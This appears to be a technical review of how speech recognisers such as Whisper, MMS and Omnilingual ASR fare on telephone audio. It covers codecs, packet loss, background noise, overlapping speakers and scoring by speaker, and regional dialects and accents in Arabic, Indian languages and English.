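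Training on other telephone conditions had already helped far more. It reduced the average error by 4.0 milliseconds, compared with no telephone training, on AMR-NB and G.723.1, an internet-telephony codec that was also missing from the training. A model can evidently learn to handle telephone speech in general without hearing every codec. For AMR-NB, more of the damage seems to come from the audio being unfamiliar than from information being permanently lost. The proportions could differ for word recognition, because finding where a word starts does not require telling "s" from "f".

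None of these experiments gives a word error rate for XLS-R, MMS or Omnilingual ASR on Opus or AMR-NB audio. The Hindi study tested a fine-tuned Whisper on Opus audio but doesn't state the bitrate, so its result can't go in the table.

### Missing packets and damaged bits

A long run of lost packets can remove several words. *The ICASSP 2024 Audio Deep Packet Loss Concealment Challenge* (2024) compared systems that fill such gaps. Word accuracy was 98% on the intact recordings and 83% on those with missing packets. With the gaps filled, it was between 81% and 84%, depending on the system, even though listeners rated the filled audio much higher than the audio with gaps.

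The test was deliberately severe. In 300 of the clips, the longest gap lasted between half a second and three seconds. At 150 words a minute, a one-second gap removes two or three words, and the remaining audio contains no information about what they were. A normal call with an occasional missing 20-millisecond packet should lose far less than 15 points.

*UniPASE* (2026), which uses data from the same challenge, finds that the share of missing packets has a stronger immediate effect on audio quality than the length of the longest gap. When 40% or more of the packets were missing, the score for how closely the speech sounds matched the original fell to 0.40, where 1 is a perfect match. Many short gaps can damage nearly every word in a sentence, while one long gap leaves the words on either side intact. TeleASR-Amharic tests large multilingual models on audio with dropouts, but always together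 with a narrow band, noise and distortion, so its results cannot show how much accuracy is lost to the dropouts alone.

A weak radio link can also deliver a packet with some of its bits wrong. Janak, Dozier and colleagues (2025), in *Conducting Mission-Critical Voice Experiments with Automated Speech Recognition and Crowdsourcing*, tested this for emergency-service radios. They coded synthetic speech with either AMR-WB or the P.25 Phase 2 codec used in such radios, then introduced bursts of one to ten wrong bits. Twenty-nine people and several recognisers, including the medium and large versions of Whisper, transcribed number plates from the recordings. They were scored on how many characters they got wrong rather than on WER.

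People made more mistakes as the bursts grew longer with the P.25 codec, but not with AMR-WB. They did better than every recogniser, most clearly on long bursts, so audio that a dispatcher can still understand may be too damaged for Whisper. The voice spelled each plate in the NATO alphabet ("Alfa", "Bravo", "Charlie"), whose words are meant to be hard to confuse over a poor link. A caller's name or street would be harder for both people and machines to recognise.

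## What do background noise and several speakers add?

A caller's microphone picks up street noise, television and other people's voices before the telephone line alters the signal. In a test of Whisper on four languages, music and everyday noise as loud as the speaker nearly doubled the word error rate, while other voices at the same volume more than quadrupled it.

### Adding noise at a chosen level

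To test noise on its own, researchers mix it into clean recordings at a chosen SNR. The power of a signal is the average of its squared samples. If the speech has power p_s, the noise needs the power

$$p_n=\frac{p_s}{10^{\mathrm{SNR}/10}},$$

which is how *Stride-k Subsampling* (2026), a study of ways to speed up Whisper, sets its noise levels. Suppose the speech has a power of 0.01 and the target is 10 decibels. The noise then needs a power of 0.001. If a street recording has a power of 0.004, the program halves every sample, which divides the power by four, and adds the result to the speech. At 0 decibels speech and noise are equally powerful, and at −10 the noise has ten times the power.

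The SNR is an average over the whole clip, and individual sounds can have a much lower ratio. In a clip with an SNR of 10 decibels, a soft "f" that is 30 decibels quieter than the average speech is 20 decibels quieter than the noise. Pauses that fill half of a clip halve its average speech power, so the program adds noise that is 3 decibels quieter relative to the words.

### Steady noise, street noise and other voices

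White noise, a steady hiss, has the same power at every frequency. Speech gets weaker towards the high frequencies, so as the hiss gets louder, it covers soft consonants long before it covers vowels. According to *Evaluating Automatic Speech Recognition Systems in Comparison With Human Perception Results* (2016), listeners in white noise have most trouble hearing where in the mouth a consonant is made, which separates "p" from "t". They can hear voicing, which separates "t" from "d", in more noise than other features. A neural recogniser of the time made more errors in a similar pattern, and in heavy noise its wrong answers tended to be "s", the speech sound most like a hiss.

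Traffic noise is strongest at low frequencies and rises and falls as vehicles pass. It leaves many consonants audible, and a telephone filter removes the rumble below 300 Hz. Background voices are harder to deal with because they share the frequencies and rhythm of the caller's speech. They also contain real words, which a recogniser may transcribe.

In *mWhisper-Flamingo for Multilingual Audio-Visual Noise-Robust Speech Recognition*, Rouditchenko, Thomas and colleagues (2025) mixed several kinds of noise, at five levels, into recorded talks. Without added noise, the unmodified medium-sized Whisper had an average WER of 12.5% across Spanish, French, Italian and Portuguese.

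| SNR | Music and everyday noise | One other talker | Babble of 30 voices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 dB | 14.0% | 16.7% | 16.9% |
| 5 dB | 16.5% | 24.6% | 26.5% |
| 0 dB | 23.2% | 52.5% | 54.5% |
| −5 dB | 37.5% | 90.4% | 93.2% |
| −10 dB | 57.9% | 108.7% | 99.2% |

At a signal-to-noise ratio of 10 decibels, the kind of noise hardly matters. At 0 decibels, background voices reduce accuracy almost as much as music and everyday noise do at −10 decibels, when that noise is ten times as powerful. With one other talker at −10 decibels, the error rate exceeds 100%, so the model must be inserting words, presumably those of the other talker, who is louder.

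Without fine-tuning, Whisper loses a similar amount of accuracy to a single background talker and to babble, but probably for different reasons. Rouditchenko and colleagues also fine-tuned Whisper on talks with added noise, including overlapping speech. At 0 decibels, this cut the error rate from 52.5% to 15.9% with one other talker, but only to 38.1% in babble. Most of the speaker's words must therefore have been recoverable with one other person talking, and the original model had failed to follow the right speaker. Babble fills the gaps that a single talker leaves and hides more of the words.

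The result for a single interfering talker may be too optimistic for telephone calls, because a caller's family or colleagues usually speak the caller's language. In the experiment, that talker always spoke English, so the fine-tuned model could have learned to ignore English when transcribing Spanish. On English talks, where that cue is missing, the same fine-tuning lowered the error rate only from 29.2% to 23.4%.

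Competing speech was also the most harmful noise in the Hindi tests by Basu and colleagues, who compared it with white noise and environmental sounds. Errors fell steadily as the SNR rose for all three. The fine-tuned Whisper and IndicConformer both performed reasonably well in white and environmental noise, but Whisper did better with competing speech. In the earlier *Voices Obscured in Complex Environmental Settings (VOICES) corpus* (2018), babble harmed recognition from distant microphones more than any other distractor.

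Noise that contains no speech mostly causes a model to replace correct words with wrong ones. *REMORA* (2026), which describes a voice-operated memory assistant, reports that added noise increased errors almost entirely through such substitutions. It also finds that mild reverberation is as damaging as substantial noise. A model can therefore lose accuracy even in a quiet room if the caller puts the telephone on the table and switches to loudspeaker.

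### Omnilingual ASR on its noisiest recordings

Keren and colleagues sorted existing recordings by how noisy they were instead of adding noise. The recordings came from the development sets of Omnilingual ASR, which are held back from training. A neural network called Squim estimated each utterance's SI-SDR without a clean copy. They then divided the utterances into eight groups by percentile: the noisiest 1%, the next 4%, the next 15%, three groups of 20%, another 15% and the cleanest 5%. For each group, they averaged the character error rate across the languages that had utterances in all eight groups.

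Errors were highest and most variable in the noisiest 1% of recordings. In the next 4%, the 7B decoder model had an average character error rate of 10% or less, whether the languages had under 10 hours of transcribed training speech, 10 to 50 hours, or more. The 7B CTC model stayed below 15% for languages with at least 10 hours. Error rates changed little from there to the cleanest recordings. Keren and colleagues conclude that their models are robust to moderate noise and that languages with little training data are no more sensitive to it than others.

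This is weaker evidence about calls than it may seem. The groups are percentiles of a collection that is mostly read speech, so the noise in its noisiest 5% of recordings might be ordinary for a call centre. The models had also trained on other recordings from the same corpora. The groups contain different speakers and sentences, as do the audio-quality groups in Voice of India, whereas the Hindi test added noise to the same recordings. In TeleASR-Amharic, added room noise raised the WER of the 7B decoder model by at least 33 points, which suggests that the model's robustness does not extend to every type of noise or language.

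Noise is also unlikely to be the main reason telephone speech is difficult for Omnilingual ASR. In a comparison of training mixtures, a 1B CTC version trained on the mixture Keren and colleagues eventually chose had a CER of 25.4% on BABEL's telephone conversations and 3.3% on audiobooks. The BABEL figure is well above the 7B model's CER on all but the noisiest recordings. Model size and the choice of languages may explain part of the difference, but conversational speech and the telephone channel presumably account for much of it.

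Whether noise is worse for languages with less training data depends partly on how one measures the loss. Rouditchenko and colleagues tested the unmodified large Whisper model in babble at 0 decibels. The WER rose from 2.1% to 21.3% in English, by far its largest training language, and from 21.3% to 56.0% on average in eight other languages. The other languages had the larger absolute increase, 35 points compared with 19, but English had the larger relative increase. Its error rate became ten times as high, while the average for the others less than tripled.

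*ASR Under Noise* (2025) tested Whisper models on Javanese and Sundanese. Before fine-tuning, their error rates were already about 70% to over 120% on clean audio, which left few correct words to lose in noise. After fine-tuning, models trained with added noise did better than those trained only on clean speech, especially at low signal-to-noise ratios.

Both of these studies tested Whisper, and neither gives a comparable breakdown by type of noise for XLS-R, MMS or Omnilingual ASR.

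### Two people on one recording

A telephone network carries the two directions of a call separately. A recording system can keep the caller and the agent on separate channels or mix them into one. Separate channels identify who is speaking and keep the voices apart when both people talk at once. With a mixed recording, the software has to separate overlapping voices and identify the speakers from the sound.

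Fisher, a collection of 11,699 English telephone conversations, has one channel per speaker. *Generating Data with Text-to-Speech and Large-Language Models for Conversational Speech Recognition* (2024) and *AG-LSEC* (2024) merge the two channels to study the harder case of mixed speech. Voice of India and the main evaluation data in NIST's OpenASR21 challenge keep the speakers separate, so their error rates include little of the error that mixing adds.

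The AMI meeting recordings give an idea of how much accuracy models lose when speakers overlap, although they are not telephone calls. HuBERT lost 15 points and WavLM lost 12 on the mixed headset recordings, which Huang and colleagues attribute to overlapping speech. WavLM's advantage over HuBERT grew from 11.7 points in segments with less than 10% overlap to 19.4 points in segments with 50% to 60%. This is probably because WavLM's pre-training mixes in noise and other voices and trains the network to predict the original speech. The wav2vec 2.0 method has no such step.

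Simply adding mixed speech to wav2vec 2.0's training data works differently, because the network has to predict the mixture. Vaessen, Ordelman and van Leeuwen (2025), in *Self-supervised learning of speech representations with Dutch archival data*, mixed a second speaker into a third of the pre-training clips. After fine-tuning, the model's error rate on clean audiobooks was 13.4%, compared with 12.4% without the mixing. They did not test it on overlapping speech.

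Overlapping speech makes models leave words out. *End-to-End Joint ASR and Speaker Role Diarization with Child-Adult Interactions* (2026) tested this with systems built on Whisper, again using speech that was not from telephone calls. It removed the pause between two utterances and slid one over the other. With one second of overlap, the smaller system's error rate rose from 33.8% to 47.2%, and the larger system's rose from 27.8% to 46.2%. In the smaller system, deletions (omitted words) rose from 12.1% to 28.2%, while substitutions and insertions changed little.

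Very short turns are especially easy for a model to miss. People on the telephone say "yes" or "mm-hm" while the other person is still talking, to show that they are listening, and the other voice may cover the whole reply.

Separate channels do not help when the second voice is in the same room as the caller or the agent. *The Voice on the Line* (Zolkepli, 2026) tested speech systems on 265 real recordings with another person talking near the microphone, which is common in call centres. NVIDIA's Parakeet recogniser had a WER of 23.19%, and almost all the errors were words spoken by somebody else. Ordinary noise suppression keeps those words because they are speech. VoxLock, a program that isolates one speaker using a short sample of their voice, lowered the WER to 4.99%, so the second voice accounted for at least 18 of the 23 points. Zolkepli ran the systems on 16 kHz files and did not report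 how the results would change over a narrowband line.

### Scoring who said what

Ordinary WER needs a single reference transcript, but two people talking at once have no single correct word order. The concatenated minimum-permutation word error rate (cpWER) avoids this problem. A program joins together everything each person said, does the same for each speaker label in the model's output, and tries every way of pairing people with labels. The pairing with the fewest errors counts:

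$$\mathrm{cpWER}=\min_{\pi}\frac{\sum_k\left(S_{k,\pi(k)}+D_{k,\pi(k)}+I_{k,\pi(k)}\right)}{\sum_k N_k},$$

where π is a pairing, k a person in the reference and N the number of words that person said. Suppose an agent asks whether a card is blocked and the caller answers quickly:

| | Reference | | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | is the card blocked | Speaker 1 | since monday |
| Caller | yes since monday | Speaker 2 | is the card blocked yes |

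Pairing the agent with speaker 2 gives two errors, an inserted "yes" for the agent and a deleted "yes" for the caller. The opposite pairing gives nine. The cpWER is therefore 2/7, or 29%, although the model recognised every word. If the model finds too few or too many speakers, *Speaker Tracking* (2026) adds empty transcripts to make the counts match, so a missed speaker's words count as deletions and an invented speaker's words count as insertions.

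*Word Error Rate Definitions and Algorithms for Long-Form Multi-talker Speech Recognition* (2025) points out that cpWER does not penalise wrong timing. A stricter version, tcpWER, matches two words only if their times are close, commonly within five seconds.

### Multi-speaker results

The results closest to telephone speech come from *SPGISpeech 2.0* (2025), a collection of conference calls in which companies discuss earnings with analysts. A small fine-tuned Canary model had an ordinary WER of 5.3% but a cpWER of 18.1%. Adding a component that tracks speakers lowered these to 4.6% and 13.4%. Even then, attributing words to the wrong speaker added almost twice as much error as misrecognizing them. Earnings calls are fairly orderly, and the collection excludes the worst overlaps and the calls on which its makers' earlier models did worst, so a customer-service call on one mixed channel could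 easily be harder.

*The Impact of Automatic Speech Transcription on Speaker Attribution* (2025) compares recognisers on Fisher, a collection of real telephone calls. For most of the recognisers, the calls were already cut into turns at times marked by people, and one commercial service received each channel separately. This removed most of the work of separating speakers, so the cpWER scores are weak evidence of how well a recogniser can tell them apart.

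Two larger comparisons use no telephone audio. Tawara, Cornell and colleagues (2026), in *Who Spoke What When?*, tested interviews, meetings and dinner parties recorded with distant microphones. Ge, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *OMNILINGUAL-MSASR*, used 297 clips from YouTube videos, which last from 20 seconds to 30 minutes and have up to 20 speakers. Their benchmark is unrelated to Meta's Omnilingual ASR.

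| Recordings (none by telephone) | Specialised system | cpWER | General model | cpWER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews, two speakers | DiCoW | 14.5% | Gemini 3.0 Flash | 58.3% |
| Meetings, three to seven speakers | DiCoW | 23.2% | Gemini 3.0 Flash | 39.1% |
| Dinner parties, four speakers | DiCoW | 34.0% | Gemini 3.0 Flash | 91.2% |
| Videos, Korean | MOSS | 19.7% | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 31.7% |
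| Videos, Spanish | MOSS | 20.6% | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 23.0% |
| Videos, Russian | MOSS | 27.1% | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 40.2% |
| Videos, Japanese | MOSS | 27.3% | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 44.1% |
| Videos, French | MOSS | 34.8% | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 44.0% |
| Videos, Thai | MOSS | 84.1% | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 245.7% |

DiCoW extends Whisper with a component that first identifies who is speaking when. MOSS is a small model built for transcripts with speaker labels. MOSS also produced the first drafts of the reference transcripts for the videos, which language experts then corrected, so its lead may be partly due to being scored against its own edited output. Ge and colleagues warn of this bias, particularly for timing.

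They attribute the poor Thai results to speakers with similar voices, but that cannot fully explain the 246%. A model that writes the right number of words but puts all of them under the wrong speakers can reach a cpWER of at most 200%. Gemini's output must therefore have contained far more words than the reference, at least as the scoring program counted them. Thai has no spaces between words, so the program may have split the two texts differently.

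The two-person interviews are the best match for a telephone call. In these interviews, DiCoW got 16.0% of words wrong in overlapping segments and 13.3% in the rest, so overlap made only a modest difference. In the meetings, the rates were 29.0% and 7.8%. Tawara and colleagues note that overlapping segments produce about 90% of all errors in the meetings, but by their counts those segments also contain 75% of the words. VibeVoice, a system built on a language model, often transcribed only the dominant speaker during overlap and dropped short replies from the others.

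Accuracy also falls as the number of speakers grows. In the video test, the cpWER of Gemini 3.7 Flash rose from 38.7% with two speakers to 111.3% with seven or more. Most service calls have two speakers, so the higher figure applies mainly to conference calls.

In *Who Said What, and Will It Be Remembered?* (2026), a system tested on 20 meetings made the most errors when it skipped overlapping speech. Its cpWER was 55.4%, compared with 42.5% when it transcribed the overlaps as they were and 34.4% when it separated the voices first. If a call is recorded with the caller and agent on separate channels, their voices don't need to be separated.

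### Do noise and a narrow band make each other worse?

To find out, researchers would need to test the same recordings in four versions: clean, with noise, with a narrow band, and with both. With E for the error rate, the interaction is

$$E(\text{both})-E(\text{noise})-E(\text{narrow})+E(\text{clean}).$$

A positive result means that the two conditions together raise the error rate by more than the sum of their separate increases. Suppose the error rate is 10% on clean audio, 15% with a narrow band and 20% with noise. Adding the two increases gives an expected rate of 25% for the combination, so a measured rate of 28% is 3 points higher than expected. But in relative terms, the narrow band multiplies errors by 1.5 and the noise by 2, which gives an expected rate of 30%, and the same 28% is lower than expected. A study would therefore have to choose between the additive and relative scales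 beforehand.

No experiment appears to have tested XLS-R, MMS, Omnilingual ASR or Whisper with noise and reduced bandwidth both separately and in combination. Basu and colleagues varied noise and bandwidth separately but never combined them. *τ-Voice* (2026), a test of automated telephone agents, adds background noise, accents and interruptions one at a time, but every condition uses G.711 at 8 kHz. Marilign and colleagues simulated telephone conditions by narrowing the band and adding noise at the same time.

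Background noise and telephone filtering together probably reduce accuracy by more than the sum of their separate effects. The telephone filter removes the hiss of an "s", and traffic noise may cover the edges of the neighbouring vowels. Either clue may be enough to identify the "s", so losing both does much more harm than losing one. Mobile codecs also compress speech by imitating a single voice, which works poorly when traffic or a second speaker is mixed in.

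White noise could have the opposite effect. It already masks the weak high frequencies, so filtering them out removes little more useful sound. The filter also can't cause new errors on words that the noise has already made unrecognisable.

The closest experimental evidence concerns neural codecs, which compress sound with a trained network and are not used in ordinary telephone networks. In *Towards General Discrete Speech Codec for Complex Acoustic Environments* (2025), the neural codec X-Codec added between 5 and 48 points to the WER, depending on the test condition. Most of the codecs tested reconstructed speech poorly at very low SNRs. The damage from coding can evidently depend heavily on the input sound, but these figures cannot be transferred to GSM or AMR.

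A team running a factorial test would also have to specify whether it measures the SNR before or after the telephone filter. White noise spread evenly up to 8,000 Hz loses 61% of its power in a filter that keeps 300 to 3,400 Hz, while speech loses much less. The measured SNR therefore improves by up to 4 decibels, even though the filter has only removed information. If the team adds noise after the filter at the same nominal SNR, the remaining speech is noisier, and the test can show an interaction that comes entirely from the mixing procedure.

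## How do regional dialects and accents change the result?

A speech model can make more than three times as many errors in one dialect of a language as in another. *Sada-ASR* (Khaled, Abd-Elnaser and colleagues, October 2026) tested 12 recognisers on Arabic. Microsoft's MAI-Transcribe-2 got 7% of words wrong in Modern Standard Arabic, the language of news and official documents, and 23% in Lebanese Arabic.

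### Sounds, words, grammar and spelling

An accent is a way of pronouncing a language. A dialect usually has its own words and grammar as well, and many dialects have no official spelling.

| What differs | What the speaker says | What the model may write |
|---|---|---|
| Sounds | "tes'" for "test" (African American English) | "Tess" |
| Words | *hayda*, Lebanese for "this" | *hadha*, the standard Arabic word |
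| Grammar | "She happy" | "She is happy" |
| Spelling | *ktir*, Lebanese for "a lot" | The same word with the standard letter for "th" instead of "t" |

Ordinary WER counts an error when a model misrecognises "test" as "Tess", and also when it recognises *ktir* but gives it the standard spelling. Spelling-aware scoring can remove errors of the second kind, although someone has to decide which forms to accept. A bank may accept "She is happy" as a transcript of "She happy", while a court may need the speaker's exact words.

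Khaled and colleagues work for EchoNova, the Dubai company that makes Sada-ASR. Sada-ASR had the lowest WER in seven of the nine varieties they tested, but in Lebanese its WER was 25.0%, compared with 23.1% for MAI-Transcribe-2. Sada-ASR used the standard spelling of "a lot" 265 times where the reference had the Lebanese spelling, and MAI-Transcribe-2 never did. When the team counted the consonant letters that differ between such spellings as equal, the gap shrank from 1.9 points to 0.5, too little to distinguish from zero.

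Spelling explains much less of the gap between Lebanese and the standard language. Sada-ASR's WER rises from 5.6% on the standard language to 25.0% on Lebanese, and its CER rises slightly more in relative terms, from 2.1% to 10.9%. If the extra errors were mostly single letters, CER would rise much less steeply than WER. Single-letter errors can also change the meaning. Sada-ASR sometimes dropped a letter from a Lebanese verb prefix, which turned "he becomes" into "I become".

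### A missing consonant and a missing word

In *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English*, Mojarad and Tang (2026) compared a difference in sound, dropping the last consonant of a cluster (as in "tes'"), with a difference in grammar, leaving out "is" or "are" (as in "They almost alike"). They tested five recognisers as released, including two wav2vec 2.0 models and the smallest English version of Whisper, on 10,036 utterances from interviews with 223 African American speakers.

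Where "is" or "are" was missing, WER was 9.7 to 13.6 points higher, depending on the recogniser. A dropped consonant added at most 3.2 points, and for four of the five recognisers the effect disappeared when each utterance counted only once.

Scoring may explain part of the larger effect. If a model adds "are" to "They almost alike", that one insertion gives a WER of 33%. But the recognisers also made more errors on other words in these utterances. The odds of correctly transcribing a word such as "almost" were 1.3 to 1.6 times as high when the speaker pronounced the "is" or "are".

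The effect of dropped consonants may be larger than it appears, because software labeled which consonants were missing. The software agreed with one human annotator on 64% of the words and with another on 41%, while the annotators agreed with each other on only 60%. This many wrong labels would make any difference between words with and without dropped consonants look smaller. The labels for missing verbs, which people checked, were more reliable.

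The combined effect of the two features was roughly the sum of their separate effects, although the confidence intervals are also consistent with a combined effect up to about four points larger. The large wav2vec 2.0 model had a lower overall WER than the base model (42.1% against 47.9%), but it lost slightly more accuracy when a verb was missing.

Pronunciation can affect accuracy even when speakers say the same words. In *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on recordings of Americans reading the same sentences. All nine made the most errors for Black speakers. The most accurate model, Qwen3-ASR 1.7B, got 8.5% of Black speakers' words wrong, compared with 2.8% of White speakers' words. However, ethnicity is only a rough stand-in for dialect, and the speakers' phones and surroundings may also have differed.

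### Voice of India by district and dialect

In Voice of India, the benchmark of unscripted telephone conversations, error rates range from about 4% in the district of Nainital to 44% in Mannarakkat. Bhogale and colleagues averaged four systems' results over all the languages recorded in each district, so the district figures reflect differences between languages as well as dialects. Nainital is in the Hindi-speaking north, and Mannarakkat is in Kerala, where most people speak Malayalam. Sarvam Audio, Gemini 3 Pro, IndicConformer and the 7B version of Omnilingual ASR together average an error rate of 8% in Hindi and 30% in Malayalam. Language alone could therefore account for more than half of the 40-point gap.

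The figures for individual districts are also based on few speakers. The Hindi recordings come from 4,270 speakers in 306 districts, an average of 14 per district. For Bhojpuri, the average is four.

Three of the benchmark's languages, Bhojpuri, Chhattisgarhi and Maithili, are closely related to Hindi. The benchmark treats the first two as dialects and follows the 2011 census in grouping them under Hindi. Maithili is one of the 22 languages that India's constitution recognises. The table shows how many points higher each system's error rate is in these languages than in Hindi.

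| System | Hindi | Chhattisgarhi | Bhojpuri | Maithili |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarvam Audio | 5.0% | +12.6 | +15.9 | +19.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 6.0% | +11.2 | +12.4 | +19.6 |
| Amazon Transcribe | 6.8% | +26.1 | +29.2 | – |
| ElevenLabs Scribe v2 | 7.7% | +12.6 | +15.8 | – |
| IndicConformer | 8.2% | +23.4 | +27.2 | +16.5 |
| Omnilingual ASR 7B | 13.7% | +12.6 | +17.7 | +34.5 |

IndicConformer has its smallest increase in Maithili, while the other three systems with a Maithili score have their largest increase there. IndicConformer supports all 22 recognised languages, which include Maithili but not Bhojpuri or Chhattisgarhi. Its results suggest that support for a dialect can matter more than the dialect's similarity to Hindi. However, the Maithili reference transcripts began as IndicConformer output, which may make its Maithili score look better than it should.

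Errors may increase further when speakers live outside their home region. Bhogale and colleagues report error rates of 55% to 65% for Chhattisgarhi speakers in Tamil Nadu, in the far south, even with the better systems. Sarvam Audio and Gemini 3 Pro average about 17% on Chhattisgarhi overall. The speakers in Tamil Nadu may mix in Tamil words or have worse connections. The benchmark has only 349 Chhattisgarhi speakers across 67 districts, so the Tamil Nadu figure could come from a handful of people.

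### Differences within Karnataka and Bihar

In Vimarsha, published in September 2026, Bhogale and colleagues mapped IndicConformer's error rates by district. The rates range from 4.6% in Bharuch, in Gujarat, to 54.9% in Koppal, in northern Karnataka. They also vary within Karnataka, from 52.2% in Gadag and 47.6% in Dharwad, both in the north, to 23.3% in Chikkaballapur and 18.2% in Hassan, both in the south. Kannada is the main language of both areas, so regional speech is a plausible cause of the difference. The team suggests that contact with Urdu and Marathi may have shaped the northern dialects.

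Vimarsha has only about ten Kannada speakers and six minutes of Kannada audio per district. Still, three northern districts would be unlikely to have such similar rates by chance, and Voice of India also shows high error rates in interior Karnataka. IndicConformer's error rate varies by less than two points between age groups and between men and women, so a test broken down only by age and gender would miss the regional differences.

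In Bihar, IndicConformer has an error rate of 14.2% in Gaya, in the south, and 35.0% in Begusarai, in the north. Bhogale and colleagues see this as a sign of dialect differences within the Hindi-speaking states. But many people in northern Bihar speak Maithili, which Vimarsha includes as a separate language, so the comparison may be between two languages. The effect of the telephone is also unclear, because only Vimarsha's conversations came over an 8 kHz line and the district figures combine them with the other recordings.

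### Too little data or too different a dialect?

Bhogale and colleagues attribute the high error rates in Bhojpuri and Maithili partly to how little of the training data is in these languages. A dialect that is rare in the data often differs a lot from the standard language, so a comparison with Hindi cannot show whether the rarity or the difference causes the errors.

Khaled and colleagues provide some evidence on the effect of dialect by describing how much of each Arabic variety Sada-ASR was trained on. Modern Standard Arabic makes up just under half of its dialect-labelled Arabic training audio, Egyptian about a fifth and Saudi about a sixth. Omani, Qatari and Lebanese each make up less than 2%.

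| Variety | Sada-ASR | MAI-Transcribe-2 | Whisper large-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modern Standard Arabic | 5.6% | 7.0% | 14.7% |
| Egyptian | 9.5% | 13.3% | 28.1% |
| Saudi | 14.7% | 16.9% | 31.1% |
| Qatari | 15.8% | 17.0% | 32.0% |
| Omani | 16.1% | 20.4% | 33.9% |
| Lebanese | 25.0% | 23.1% | 45.4% |

Sada-ASR is nearly as accurate in Omani and Qatari as in Saudi, although it had at least eight times as much Saudi training audio. The three are neighbouring varieties, so the Saudi recordings probably helped with the other two. Lebanese, with a similarly small share of the training audio, has a much higher error rate. Accuracy in a dialect may therefore depend on data from related dialects as well as on the amount of data from the dialect itself.

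The Lebanese recordings may also be harder, since all 12 systems made the most errors on them. To separate the causes, researchers could train on equal amounts of each dialect. Mojarad and Tang cite a study of Irish that balanced its training data this way and still found unequal accuracy between dialects.

Results also vary a great deal between test sets. In *Arab Voices* (2026), the lowest error rate among 14 models was 10.2% for Modern Standard Arabic, 34.8% for Egyptian and 53.7% for Gulf Arabic. In *Almieyar* (2026), in which speakers describe pictures, results differ by up to 12.8 points between Gulf dialects and up to 16.8 points between North African ones. A single score for "Gulf Arabic" can therefore hide a large difference between two countries.

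Khaled and colleagues reproduce published scores for the 7B version of Omnilingual ASR that range from 8.8% on the Arabic part of Common Voice to 56.5% on Casablanca, which covers several dialects. Common Voice is read speech, so speaking style may explain part of that difference. None of these Arabic results isolates telephone audio. EchoNova built Sada-ASR for customer-service calls but trained it without simulated codecs or added noise.

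### The ML-SUPERB 2.0 challenge

The broadest comparison of standard languages and dialects comes from a competition held for the Interspeech 2025 conference. In *The ML-SUPERB 2.0 Challenge*, Chen, Meng and colleagues (2025) assembled one test of 149 languages and another of 93 accents and dialects, with ten minutes of audio per language or variety. Teams could use any training data but did not know which varieties the second test contained. They uploaded their models to a server that ran them offline and returned only the scores.

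For comparison, the organisers tested several existing models. They left self-supervised models such as XLS-R and MMS unchanged and trained a small CTC recogniser on top of each, with one hour of speech per language. They used Whisper as released. The table gives character error rates.

| Model | 149 languages | 93 accents and dialects |
|---|---|---|
| XLS-R 1B | 53.5% | 68.0% |
| MMS 1B | 57.1% | 65.9% |
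| XEUS | 40.2% | 68.7% |
| Whisper large-v3 | 43.2% | 44.3% |

XEUS, a self-supervised model built for thousands of languages, has the lowest error rate on the general test, but its error rate rises by 28.5 points on accents and dialects, compared with only 1.1 points for Whisper. Three teams submitted five systems, and the best had an error rate of about 38.5% on accents and dialects. That is 30.2 points lower than XEUS's but only about six points lower than Whisper's without any adaptation.

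These differences do not measure the effect of dialect alone, because the two tests use different recordings and different mixes of languages. For languages in its training data, Whisper had a CER of 40.7% on the general test and 28.0% on accents and dialects. For other languages, its CER was 76.2% on the general test and 59.9% on accents and dialects. Dialects are unlikely to be easier than standard speech, so the recordings or the choice of languages probably favoured the dialect test. The general-test figures are also hard to reconcile with Whisper's overall CER of 43.2%. Its training covered at most 97 of the 149 languages, so an average that weighted every language equally would be above 50%.

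Dialects also made it harder for most models to identify the language. XEUS identified it correctly for 76% of the general test but only 34% of the accent and dialect test. Such errors can cause a model to produce output in the wrong language. Feng, Tan and Pilanci (2026) found in *Convex Low-resource Accent-Robust Language Detection in Speech Recognition* that a better language detector reduced Whisper large-v3's WER from 40.4% to 28.6% on 24 accents of five languages.

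Newer models have not reliably closed the gap between English accents. *Connecting the Dots* (Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 systems released between 2021 and 2025 on eight sets of recordings. In each set, it compared a standard American or southern British accent with the accent that had the highest average error rate. The average gap ranged from 9 to 26 points, and it shrank significantly over time in only two sets. Choosing the hardest accent makes these gaps larger than a typical speaker would experience, and most of the accents are those of people who learned English as a second language.

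Newer systems don't always handle accents better. On one set of short sentences, the WER for speakers whose first language is Nkore, a Ugandan language, was 65 points higher with MMS than with an earlier Whisper model. Omnilingual ASR, the newest system in the test, had a gap of about 9 points between Irish and southern British English, the same as the average across all 16 systems.

### Dialect and telephone audio together

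A strong regional accent and a poor telephone line may together reduce accuracy by more than the sum of their separate effects. No published experiment appears to have tested this with XLS-R, MMS, Omnilingual ASR or Whisper. *On the Language and Gender Biases in PSTN, VoIP and Neural Audio Codecs* (2025) compares the effects of telephone and internet codecs by language and gender, but not by dialect. *Self-supervised Adaptive Pre-training of Multilingual Speech Models for Language and Dialect Identification* (2023) tests how well XLS-R identifies Arabic dialects, but uses television broadcasts instead of telephone audio.

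Ginjala and colleagues ran the closest experiment, degrading accented English with noise, echo, inserted silence and missing stretches of sound. With noise at a signal-to-noise ratio of 10 decibels, Qwen3-ASR 1.7B's error rate rose from 7.8% to 11.3% for Indian accents and fell from 4.6% to 3.9% for Canadian ones. The gap between the two accents more than doubled, from 3.2 to 7.4 points. Noise should not make Canadian speech easier to recognise, so chance probably contributed to the wider gap.

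However, when the team damaged the audio more severely by silencing 30% of it, the ratio of the highest to the lowest error rate among the ethnic groups fell for all nine models, because every group's error rate was now high. The team left out filters, which other researchers had already studied, and did not test telephone codecs.

A telephone line could widen or narrow the accuracy gap between dialects, depending on which sounds distinguish them. If a dialect word is rare in the training data, the model has to rely more on how the word sounds, so a missing "s" or "f" does more harm. But a lost packet can also remove the final "t" of "test" for a speaker who pronounces it, which would bring that pronunciation closer to the "tes'" of a speaker who doesn't.

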